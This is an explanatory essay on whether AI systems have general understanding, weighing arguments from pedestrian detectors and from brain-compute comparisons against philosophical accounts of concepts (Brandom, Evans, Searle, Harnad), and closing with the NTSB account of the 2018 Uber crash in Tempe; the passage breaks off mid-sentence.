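# Whether AI systems have general understanding, and what comparing their computing power with brains can show

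## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

A pedestrian detector is a program that marks the people in images from a car's cameras. For each person, it returns the coordinates of a box around them and the label "pedestrian". To do this, the program only needs to respond differently to people than to everything else. It doesn't need to represent that people have intentions, can be injured, or have lives away from the road.

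Philosophers, cognitive scientists and computer scientists disagree about whether a system like this understands anything, and about whether artificial intelligence (AI) in general does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "deeply divided" on programs that produce language. Two arguments offer a quick answer. One draws a conclusion about AI from what the detector seems to lack. The other compares the computing power of AI systems with that of animal brains and infers how much understanding to expect.

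### The two inferences

The first argument depends on the difference between discrimination and a concept. A system discriminates pedestrians if it reliably responds differently to them than to other things, whatever produces the response. A concept is a representation of a kind of thing, linked to what follows from being that thing and usable in many thoughts and tasks. Anyone with the concept of a person knows that a person painted on the side of a truck will not step into the road, and can use the same concept to plan a dinner. Wolfram Burgard, who worked on Toyota's self-driving cars, raised the painted figure in IEEE Spectrum's *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars Say AI Still Has a Way to Go* as a case where a car's sensors may leave the decision unclear.

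General understanding is understanding that carries over from one task or domain to others, including unfamiliar ones. Inference A then runs:

1. The system sorts Xs from other things correctly.
2. The system has no concept of X.
3. So the system, or AI in general, lacks general understanding.

People do argue this way. Sam Anthony, technology chief of Perceptive Automata, a firm with a rival product to promote, stated premise 2 when he distinguished software that treats pedestrians as people with goals and desires from software that merely matches them to a set of numbers. The Conversation's *Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles reminds us how far driverless car AI still has to go* starts from mistakes instead of successes (one car took the yellow moon for a traffic light), then makes the jump in step 3 to what "current algorithms" lack.

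Inference B ignores what the system does and looks at how much arithmetic it can do:

1. The system's computing power matches that of an insect's brain, or a mouse's.
2. So the system's understanding is about that of an insect, or a mouse.

A's answer is that the car lacks general understanding, while B's answer is a degree of understanding, about equal to a bee's. Both can be true of the same car only if bees lack general understanding too.

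### Networks, brains and computing power

Most of the systems in dispute are neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units, usually in layers. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum, usually after a small adjustment. If a unit receives 0.5 and 0.2 and its weights are 2 and −1, it computes 1.0 − 0.2 and passes on 0.8. The weights are parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Large networks have billions of parameters.

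Training sets a network's parameters. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Harvard computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains it using a network that finds tumours. The parameters start out random. Engineers feed in hundreds of scans with tumours and hundreds without, and adjust the parameters whenever the answers are wrong, until the network settles on the right output. Nobody gives it a definition of a tumour. After training, a hospital can run the network on a new scan to get an answer, and the parameters don't change.

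A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes the training. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words or fragments of words. One common method, for example, splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". The network then learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so that after "The capital of France is" it should give "Paris" a high probability. Further training usually follows, to teach the model to follow instructions, give answers that human raters prefer, and write out intermediate steps before it answers.

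The units in such networks are often called neurons, after the nerve cells that loosely inspired them. A biological neuron receives signals from other cells and fires an electrical pulse when their combined effect is strong enough. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, a sensory neuron from the thigh muscle carries pulses to the spinal cord, where it excites, across a synapse, a motor neuron that makes the leg kick. Researchers often compare synapses with parameters because both govern how strongly one unit acts on the next. The comparison is loose because a synapse is a living structure whose strength can change from moment to moment, while a parameter is a number that normally stays fixed while the network runs.

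A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers stored with a movable decimal point. The little unit above used two multiplications and one addition, or three FLOP. If it handles 100 images a second, it runs at 300 FLOP/s. FLOP counts an amount of work, and FLOP/s is the rate at which it is done. Training compute is the total number of operations that went into training a system. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. A machine working at 10^18 FLOP/s would need 10^8 seconds for that, a little over three years. Running compute is what the trained system uses to do its work, measured per second or per output.

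Inference B needs an AI system's running compute and a matching rate for the brain. Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so researchers must convert the activity of neurons and synapses into FLOP/s, and the result depends on which cellular details they think matter.

### What understanding is, and what it is not

For both inferences, understanding means grasping a subject well enough to draw conclusions about it, explain it, and handle new cases. Accounts differ on what else understanding requires. Most accept that it comes in degrees and is shown through abilities. *Understanding Is a Process* adopts these two criteria, among others, from earlier work, but acknowledges that even these are disputed.

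Understanding is always understanding of something. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) puts every question about it in the form "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is a target such as English syntax or falling bodies. Intelligence has no such target, so a highly intelligent person may understand no Portuguese. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition that *The limits of machine intelligence* (Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, 2019) adopts.

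Performance on a task is also distinct from understanding. In the early twentieth century, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to solve sums, until investigators found that he was responding to involuntary cues in his trainer's body language. *Does Machine Understanding Require Consciousness?* asks whether today's high-scoring systems might be doing something similar. Chen and colleagues give a cleaner example, with no trick involved. Two programs predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up the answer in a table of past observations and scores 83% on a test. The other computes *d* = ½*gt*², where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *t* is the time, and scores 76% because the formula leaves out air resistance. Which program understands falling objects better?

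On an ability-based account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do, and someone who goes by the test score alone will pick the table. On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal structure, and the formula does better by that standard because it contains the relation between time and distance. The disagreement narrows if the test includes a time missing from the table, since only the formula can then give an answer. So even those who define understanding by ability have a reason to care less about the score than about how well the ability extends to new cases.

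Philosophers disagree about whether understanding also requires consciousness, meaning subjective experience. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a mother says that her thirteen-year-old daughter has no idea yet of love. She means that the girl has not yet had the experience. The example suggests that understanding love requires experience, but it doesn't extend well to subjects like long division. Even for love, Chen and colleagues suggest, experience might be the only way to acquire the right internal model without being part of the understanding itself. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, which is roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that humans have, and attributes only functional understanding to language models. If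 the definition of understanding includes experience, neither of the two inferences can answer the question, because there is no accepted measure of experience and neither a missing concept nor a count of operations would provide one.

Whether an AI system understands depends heavily on how understanding is defined. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) argues that a system understands a property of a thing if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, connects stably to the thing, and supports reliable prediction. On this account, many current networks qualify, though they fall short of the scientific ideal. The philosopher Cheryl Chen told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the world" in a way that ChatGPT is not. Freeborn and Chen could agree on every fact about a network and still disagree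 about whether it understands. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) holds that many disputes in the field are like this, and rightly adds that clearer definitions alone will not settle them. Once people choose a criterion, they still have to find out whether the system meets it.

### Where inference A needs support

Even premise 1 assumes more than it seems to. Before engineers vouch for a detector, they specify the conditions under which they vouch for it. Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* gives examples of such conditions: the person is between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, between three and fifty metres from the car, and less than half hidden. Even within these limits, a detector can be less reliable for some people than for others. Researchers at King's College London tested eight detectors and found them less accurate for children than for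 adults (*Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists*, 2023).

Premise 2 is harder to establish, because it claims an absence. The detector's label, "pedestrian", doesn't show whether the detector has the concept. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticized colleagues for begging the question by naming part of their program "UNDERSTAND". Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived his phrase for this habit, "wishful mnemonics". McDermott's remedy, quoted in *Wishful mnemonics* (2023), was to call the part "G0034" and see whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood. The label "pedestrian" should be tested in the same way. But a bare number is no evidence that a concept is missing. Chen and colleagues discuss an image classifier whose output for strawberries is "class 949". Some philosophers would say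 that this output is about strawberries, because photographs of strawberries shaped it in training.

That leaves two ways to support premise 2. Researchers can look inside the network for the representation in question, or they can test whether the system does what a concept would let it do. Both methods can mislead. Shevlin and colleagues point out that an animal may fail a test of reasoning because it cannot keep its attention on the task, in which case the failure is weak evidence about its reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann object to the common habit of treating a language model's failure on one kind of problem as proof that it lacks the whole capacity, since capacities come in degrees. Success can mislead too. People who can explain something can usually also predict it and fix it when it goes wrong, so doing one of these well is fair evidence that they can do the others. Queloz and Beckmann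 (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this inference is hazardous for language models, because many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each answer.

The conclusion about the detector hardly needs premise 2. A program that only draws boxes around people has one task, and general understanding by definition carries over between tasks. The step from the detector to AI in general is contested, and it has become harder to justify. In 2019, Shevlin and colleagues used as examples the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo, which learned by playing millions of games against itself and could apply none of what it learned to anything else. Language systems of the time were often narrow too. Engineers trained one on labelled examples to translate and another to judge the mood of a review. Then, as Keller and Eisenmann recount, networks trained only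 to predict the next token proved able to handle a vast range of tasks. Many of today's strongest models also take in images, audio or video, and the products built on them add search, external memory and software tools.

It is therefore unclear what a finding about a detector shows about a language model with a search engine and a camera feed. Both are neural networks whose parameters come from training on examples, so an advocate of inference A could claim that no system made this way can acquire concepts. That would connect the two cases, but it is a much broader claim, and the detector is at most one instance of it. Queloz and Beckmann recommend that we stop judging AI as a class. A doctor reading a machine's diagnosis needs to know whether that system has grasped that disease, and an answer that is the same for every system does not help her.

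### Where inference B needs support

B is an argument from how much a system can compute to a conclusion about what it computes. The same chip, running at the same FLOP/s, can simulate tomorrow's weather, draw the scenery of a video game or look for pedestrians. To support a conclusion about understanding, the argument needs a further premise, roughly that systems with equal computing power use it equally well on similar work. Equal computing power doesn't guarantee that. A mouse's brain also has to coordinate muscles and regulate heartbeat and temperature, whereas a detector can use all its computing power to process pixels. One of them might also need far more operations than the other to get the same result.

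A weaker version of the claim is that computing power only limits what a system can do, so a system with much less of it than a mouse's brain cannot do what the mouse does. This still assumes that brains use each operation about as efficiently as a computer could. If brains use a thousand times as many operations as they need, a machine could match the mouse with a thousandth of the computing power.

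## Philosophical arguments about what it takes to have a concept

Premise 2 of inference A is that the detector lacks a concept, so the premise is only as clear as the account of concepts it relies on. Philosophers were debating such accounts before cars had cameras, and one of their best-known examples is a bird that responds to things much as a pedestrian detector does.

### Brandom's parrot

In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, the philosopher Robert Brandom uses the example of a parrot to explain an idea he finds in the work of Wilfrid Sellars. The parrot has been trained to squawk "That's red" at red things in just the circumstances in which a person would say it. Both the parrot and the person can discriminate red things from others. Nobody could learn about the world by looking without the ability to discriminate, but even thermostats have it, as does a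 lump of iron, which rusts in some environments and not in others.

Unlike the parrot, the person can use the response in reasoning. She treats "that's red" as following from "that's scarlet", as a reason to say "that's coloured", and as ruling out "that's green". For Brandom, to apply a concept is to make a claim that can serve as a premise and as a conclusion. Grasping the concept is the practical skill of telling what follows from the claim, what would be evidence for it and what is incompatible with it.

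In *Conceptual Content and Discursive Practice*, Brandom sorts these links into three kinds. A passenger who says that there is a pedestrian in the lane commits herself to there being a person in the lane, whether or not she has thought about it. She also has some entitlement, though no obligation, to conclude that the person will soon reach the kerb. And she loses any entitlement to say that the lane is empty. Brandom speaks of commitment because, on his account, to assert something is to make oneself answerable for it, so that others may ask for reasons.

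The detector can discriminate, within limits, as the parrot can. It outputs a box, a label and usually a confidence score, and on its own it does nothing further with them. It doesn't infer "person" or "can be hurt" from "pedestrian". Some detectors choose among several labels, so a high score for "pedestrian" lowers the score for "cyclist", which looks a little like incompatibility. But the same arithmetic would make "pedestrian" and "wearing a hat" exclude each other if an engineer listed them as rival labels.

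A detector's confidence score does not show that it can withhold a judgment for a reason. In Sellars's example of someone who can, John sells ties and starts calling blue ties green when his shop gets electric lighting. He later learns to say "it looks green", which expresses his first response without endorsing it. He holds back because his other beliefs, about lamps and about ties, count against what he was about to say. A score of 0.6 comes from the same process as the label, not from other beliefs that count against it.

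In a car, another program uses the labelled box to apply the brakes, so the label has at least one consequence. That would not satisfy Brandom, who classes the ability to avoid obstacles as mere responsiveness. But a planning program can also use the label to predict that a pedestrian beside a crossing will step out, or to leave more room for a pedestrian than for a post. Each further use makes the label a bit more like a premise. Brandom's parrot and speaker are extremes, and he doesn't say how many inferential links a noise needs to count as a claim.

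A language model asked whether scarlet things are red, or whether something can be red and green all over, will usually answer correctly and give reasons if pressed. Alan Turing compared his imitation game to an oral examination, which can reveal whether a candidate understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) draws on this remark and distinguishes a friendly judge, who chats and takes the answers at face value, from an expert who probes for weak points. Language models do well with the friendly judge, but according to Rapaport the expert can still tell them from an ideally intelligent person.

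A model that goes from "red" to "coloured" may not be inferring at all, but associating words, as it can when it completes "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Millière and Buckner's survey *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026) explains a relevant distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some computations depend on their particular contents, as the step to "cat" does, while others apply one procedure whatever the contents, as when a reasoner goes from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*" to "*q*". A system with only the first kind would not be reasoning, however many associations it had learned. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* recalls a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not say who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, although anyone who asserts the first fact is committed to the second. Still, people also miss consequences of what they say, and one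 lapse in an older model is weak evidence. Controlled tests of concept use are needed to show whether such lapses form a pattern.

A speaker who affirms something when asked one way and denies it when asked another has not clearly asserted anything. Millière and Buckner report that this instability is one reason philosophers hesitate to credit language models with beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that models do have beliefs and intentions, because we identify their outputs as answers by the same everyday practice that we use with people, and answering a question presupposes both. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that people also read understanding into ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, and that better conversation may only make the illusion stronger. The ease with which we treat a system as a speaker therefore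 seems to be weak evidence that it understands, though Freire and colleagues add that the attribution need not always be mistaken.

A model trained only on text can respond to the word "red" but not to red things. Brandom, borrowing Kant's terms, calls responses without inferences "blind" and inferences without responses "empty". He allows that people apply some concepts, which he calls theoretical, only by inference, but he doesn't think a whole language could consist of them. So on his account the detector lacks inferences and the text-only model lacks responses to things, while a model with a camera could have both.

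### The generality constraint

Gareth Evans proposed a different test in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Anyone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *b* is *F* and that *a* is *G*, for any *b* and *G* they have an idea of. If Maria can think that Anna is tall, and can think about Ben and about being tired, then she can think that Ben is tall and that Anna is tired. Evans held that a thought draws on separate abilities, each of which the thinker can use in other thoughts. Someone who could think "Anna is tall" only as a whole, without being able to use its parts separately, would have no concept of tallness.

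A bare detector has only one predicate. It can register pedestrians in different places, but it has no second predicate *G* to recombine with the first, so the test hardly applies. Suppose engineers add a tracker, which numbers each box and follows it from frame to frame, and a network that estimates direction of travel. The system can now register that box 17 is a pedestrian, that box 18 is a cyclist, and that either is moving left. It can form every combination in this tiny vocabulary, so it satisfies the constraint.

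This surprising result shows how easily a system with few predicates can meet the constraint. The constraint is much harder to meet for a thinker with many concepts, because the number of combinations grows so fast that nobody could have learned each one separately. Evans was concerned with how concepts combine, and a label may combine freely with others even if nothing follows from it, which is the fault Brandom finds in the parrot. Evans also set a strict requirement for thinking about a particular object at all, which a track number might not meet.

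A related debate concerns systematicity, the fact that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks either cannot account for this or can do so only by implementing a traditional symbol-manipulating program. A model's ordinary performance is poor evidence of systematicity, because the model may have met any given combination in training. Researchers therefore train networks on small artificial languages and withhold some combinations for testing.

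Millière and Buckner report that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are nearly perfect at putting known words into known structures, even in new combinations. Transformers at first failed almost completely with new structures, such as phrases nested more deeply than in training, although later work attributes much of that failure to quirks of the test. Evans's constraint is about swapping familiar elements within a familiar form, so the near-perfect result is the relevant one. But that result is about strings of symbols, and a program that fills in blanks at random can also produce "*b* is *F*" for every *b* and *F*. For the new combination to count as a thought, the system has to be able to use it afterwards, for example by drawing inferences from it, so Evans's test has to be combined with something like Brandom's.

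### Searle's room

John Searle devised the Chinese Room in 1980 to show that no performance, however good, is enough for understanding. In the thought experiment, which Nonzero retells, Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese, but people outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses rules based only on the symbols' shapes to choose which symbols to send back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, though he understands none of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position because it has "only a syntax but no semantics", meaning that it has rules for handling symbols but no grasp of what they are about.

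The standard answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply, which says that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and paper. The man is only one part of that system, and nobody expects a single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain to understand Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what any symbol means. Defenders of the reply can answer that a man who runs a program in his head need not understand what the program understands. The remaining disagreement rests mostly on intuition. Searle thinks it obvious that there is no understanding anywhere in the man, and his opponents doubt that the man could tell.

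Nonzero claims that language models refute Searle's Chinese room argument. During training, a model assigns each word a list of numbers, which are its coordinates in a space of thousands of dimensions where words with similar meanings lie close together. In a simplified version with two dimensions, lethality and speed, "rattlesnake" is at (8, 3) and "tiger" is at (10, 10). Nonzero concludes that the model has semantics and Searle's room did not, because his rulebook contained no such map.

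But Searle could do the model's arithmetic by hand, using a very long book containing all the numbers, without learning a word of Chinese. Nonzero makes a stronger point about models connected to cameras, which can name an apple held in front of them and then suggest desserts. Searle had an answer to that too, since the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more symbols.

If Searle is right, his argument applies to every program, whatever it does. Even a car that guessed pedestrians' moods and wrote perceptive novels about them would not understand people just by running its program. The argument therefore doesn't depend on how narrow the detector is. Someone who accepts the Chinese Room doesn't need inference A, and Searle's argument doesn't support a case based on what the detector lacks.

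### Words and the world

Stevan Harnad (1990) described what is missing more specifically, calling it the symbol grounding problem. Someone who tries to learn a language from a dictionary written in that language can look up one word after another without ever connecting them to the things they refer to. A model trained only on text seems to have the same problem. The pedestrian detector avoids it because light from actual people produces its label. The detector has a simple kind of grounding but makes hardly any inferences.

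Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a story in 2020. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a very clever octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it cuts the cable and poses as one of the two people. It can manage small talk. But when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

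The bear example now gives the argument little support. The octopus had read only two people's messages, whereas language models train on trillions of words, including many about bears, and can give usable advice. But Bender and Koller's main claim was about meaning, which they defined as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argued that a learner who receives only expressions cannot recover what the speaker intends. By this definition, a model could give excellent advice about bears without having learned what "bear" means.

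Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the definition. In Millière and Buckner's account, they reply that a concept's meaning comes from its role among other concepts. "Justice" has no obvious object to point at, and "perpetual motion machine" has none at all, yet both are meaningful. People's writing is full of evidence about how concepts relate, so a model can learn the roles from text. This view is close to Brandom's and has similar difficulties. If meaning depends on the whole network of concepts, a change anywhere in it could change every meaning. It is also unclear whether statistical links between words amount to inferential ones. The reply draws on the theory of the philosopher Ned Block, who included links to perception and action in a concept's role, and a text-only model doesn't have those links in any straightforward way.

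Others reply that a word's history can supply the missing connection. According to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a speaker can refer to Aristotle while knowing next to nothing about him, because a chain of earlier speakers links the name to him. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a model trained on those speakers' words may belong to the same chain. But Kripke required each new speaker to intend to use the name as others had, and it is disputed whether a model intends anything.

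Coelho Mollo and Millière (2025) look for a connection to the world inside the model. They draw on theories of representation that mainly require an internal state to carry information about some feature of the world and the system to use that information. The theories also use the state's history to explain how it can misrepresent something. Suppose a state in a frog's brain responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. If evolution selected that state for catching flies, it represents flies, and the response to the bee is an error.

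Mollo and Millière argue that human feedback in later training selects a language model's internal states for how well they track the world, because the raters reward factual accuracy. Training on text alone appears to select states only for predicting text. On their account, the history of selection is what matters, and a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient. The survey that reports this argument, which Millière co-wrote, acknowledges that it is controversial whether actual language models exploit structures that correspond to the real world.

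The detector also meets this theory's conditions for representation. Its states carry information about pedestrians and produce the boxes, and training selected them for marking what human annotators had marked. When it boxes a figure painted on a truck, it makes an error, as the frog does with the bee. So the detector can represent pedestrians, and misrepresent other things as pedestrians, without having a concept in Brandom's or Evans's sense.

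Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that models draw on connections that people have already made between words and the world, and reach a sceptical conclusion. In their view a language model gets around the grounding problem without solving it. Their mathematics compares two sets. For a person in situation *h*, *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) contains the propositions that an ideally placed human could draw from reliable content, and *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) contains those that the user takes from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

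*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*),

that is, if it adds nothing that the human could not have got from the content. Anything extra counts as a hallucination, even if it happens to be true.

This is a useful definition of a reliable answer, but it only compares answers. The conclusion about grounding also needs the premise that language models have no unmediated access to the world. Floridi and colleagues represent this access as an arrow for experience from the person to the world, with no equivalent for the model. That is fair for a text-only model. But the human route they analyse also includes other people's writing, which is how most people know about Antarctica, and we don't usually say that someone who has never been there has no understanding of it. Floridi and colleagues would have to reply that the reader has experienced cold, snow and distance elsewhere. That leaves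 open how much experience a system needs, what sort it needs, and whether input from a camera supplies any.

### One barrier or several kinds of understanding

In 1986 the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020) reports on a 2018 workshop at the Santa Fe Institute that took its name from the phrase. The thirty participants, from fields including robotics, animal behaviour and philosophy, shared the intuition that AI systems lacked humanlike understanding. They listed what accompanies understanding in people and other animals, but did not try to define it. The list included a basic grasp of objects and causes from early in life, the ability to apply abstract ideas in new situations, models of one's own thinking, and a body.

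One participant suggested a test for the concept of jumping. A machine that has the concept should jump when told to, point out who else is jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, avoid hitting the ceiling, and jump gently near people. In a similar test for "pedestrian", the system should mark the pedestrian in a photograph, which is the only part a detector passes. It should also pick out the pedestrian in a story, expect her to wait for a gap in the traffic, and recognize that she stops being a pedestrian when she gets on a bus.

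Mitchell's list is harder to use against AI in general. She calls its items correlates, and something that accompanies understanding in every animal may still be unnecessary for it. For example, infants begin to understand other people's goals only when they can reach for things themselves. This is good evidence about how humans develop this understanding, but it doesn't show that a body is necessary for it, and Mitchell notes that ideas about embodiment remain controversial. The list also contrasts animals with the narrow systems of 2018, which didn't need representations that would transfer. Language models are not narrow in that way.

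Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI’s large language models*, describe how these models divided AI researchers. Until recently, they write, researchers broadly agreed that AI systems did not understand their data as humans do. For example, face-recognition software does not understand that faces are parts of bodies, or what it means to "face" bad news. But in a 2022 survey answered by 480 language researchers, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some nontrivial sense". Agreeing meant only that such understanding was possible in principle, not that any system at the time had it.

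People who think AI systems understand cite their performance. Their opponents reply that a model may use the word "tickle" but has never felt one, and that it can score highly by using enormous stores of correlations to find shortcuts no human would notice. Mitchell and Krakauer lean towards the sceptics about the AI models of 2023. They argue that human understanding rests on concepts in the form of causal models, which are compact, require little data, and let people explain, imagine alternatives and intervene. They compare this kind of understanding to the progress from Ptolemy's epicycles to Newton's gravity.

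But Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that a system that succeeds by using correlations on a scale beyond any human may have a new kind of understanding. This kind would suit problems with a great deal of recorded data, while the human kind suits problems where data are scarce and causes matter. One of their examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The proposal is attractive because it replaces a yes-or-no question with one about which kind of understanding a system has. However, without some limit on what counts as a kind of understanding, every successful predictor has one, including the table of falling objects that scored 83%. Mitchell and Krakauer leave that limit to future research.

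Functional accounts try to explain what it takes to have a concept by naming abilities. *Six misconceptions about large language models* recommends asking which concrete tasks a system reliably performs, and treating whether it has beliefs or desires as a separate question. Beckmann and Queloz divide a language model's understanding into tiers according to what researchers find inside it. Millière and Buckner show that reasoning can be graded in a similar way. Paul Boghossian sets a demanding standard, on which a reasoner must take her premises to support her conclusion. A middle standard requires only rule-governed steps between sentence-like representations. Buckner defends a lower one, designed to include animals without language, on which flexible judgements of similarity can be enough. A language model might meet the lowest standard but not the highest, and there would be no further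 fact about whether it "really" reasons.

### Could the concept just be a thinner one?

If a system can have a concept to some degree, premise 2 needs to be reconsidered. A detector plainly lacks the human concept of a person, but it may still have a lesser concept of one.

Children give some support to the second answer. A four-year-old knows that people talk, want things and get hurt. She knows little about their organs and nothing about their legal rights, and she may not know that they all die. Yet nobody denies that she has a concept of a person. Her concept has fewer links than an adult's, but she uses them throughout her life, including when she plays, asks for help, draws and lies. If she is told that the figure in a shop window is a mannequin, she stops expecting it to answer, although it looks the same as before. John learned to make the same kind of correction in the tie shop.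 A detector that labels the mannequin a person can't be corrected this way; engineers would have to retrain it or add another program to overrule it.

The thin-concept reply also needs a minimum requirement for having a concept, or it becomes trivial. If any response with any consequence counted, a land mine would have a thin concept of a footstep. Bees can learn to tell human faces apart, but that alone would be a poor reason to credit them with a concept of a person. Brandom's account provides a minimum of sorts, because it holds that a claim gets its content from its relations to other claims, so nobody can have exactly one concept. The child has a small web of such relations, but a detector with one label has none. In the detector's case, we can therefore infer "no concept" from "no human concept".

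A whole driving system might have a concept of some kind. Suppose its software links "pedestrian" to "crossing", "kerb" and "cyclist", and uses these links to predict who will move where. The web of links is small, but it seems stubborn to insist that the system has no concept at all. Everything it does with the label "pedestrian" concerns how a certain kind of body moves near a road. It would be fair to call this a thin concept of a pedestrian, but not of a person, because none of the links depends on the pedestrian having a life. A child's concept may also be thin, but it is a concept of persons partly because she uses the word as adults do and lets them correct her.

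A colour-blind man can have the concept of red even though he can't reliably tell red from green by looking. He knows that nothing is both red and green all over, that tomatoes redden as they ripen, and that the red traffic light is usually the top one, and he asks somebody when it matters. The parrot is better at spotting red things, but only the man meets Brandom's criterion, because he can use the claim that something is red as a premise.

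A colour-blind man can have the concept of red, which shows that a lack of perception need not mean a lack of the concept. This gives some support to those who think text-only language models have concepts. But sceptics can reply that the man sees the tomato, feels that it has gone soft and tastes that it is ripe, so his concept of red depends on other concepts that are in contact with the world. A text-only model has no concepts with that contact, unless the histories described by Mandelkern and Linzen, or by Mollo and Millière, provide it. A model that also takes in images is more like the colour-blind man, because some of its concepts are connected to perception and the rest can depend on those.

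## What driving systems show about recognising pedestrians

Other programs in a car use a pedestrian detector's label to decide where the car should go and when it should brake. Their behaviour gives some indication of what "pedestrian" means within the system. The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's logs and published an unusually detailed account of its software.

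### From sensor to brake

Uber's system was modular, a chain of separate programs that each passed its results to the next. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the chain. A lidar on the roof measured distances by timing reflections of laser pulses, eight radars did the same with radio waves, and cameras recorded images. The car also had a detailed map of its route, including kerbs, lane markings and traffic signals, and could drive itself only on routes Uber had mapped.

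When the sensors picked up an object, the software tracked it, calculated its speed and heading, and put it in one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" for anything unknown. The software then assigned the object a goal based on its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. The software combined this goal with the object's tracking history (where the sensors had already detected it) to generate several possible paths for the object. If one of these paths crossed the car's own, the planning program changed the car's speed or direction.

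"Pedestrian" was one of the system's four labels, and it mainly affected how the software predicted paths. The software assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could still extend her observed movement to predict that she would cross the road, but only while it kept classing her as a pedestrian. It also assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", which it treated as stationary and ignored as an obstacle unless the object was directly in the car's path.

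This label had more consequences than the squawk of Brandom's parrot, because it affected which movements the car prepared for. But Uber's engineers had designed those consequences. They had also designed the software to stop using an object's tracking history whenever its class changed, which mattered a great deal in Tempe. After such a change, the software treated an object that had been moving steadily for two seconds as if it had just appeared.

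### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's automated driving system was driving north at about 44 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. A 49-year-old woman was walking her bicycle across the road from the left, where there was no crosswalk. The timeline below comes from the log in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

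| Seconds before impact | Label | Prediction and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and moving along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
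| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | None | Operator takes the wheel |

When the radar first detected the woman, the car was about 350 feet away. Stopping from 44 mph in that distance takes a deceleration of just under 2 metres per second squared, about a quarter of the maximum Uber allowed the system. But until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software didn't predict that she would enter the car's path. Each time her label changed before then, the software lost her history and treated her as stationary. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle or a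 bicycle normally would, although she was walking across it.

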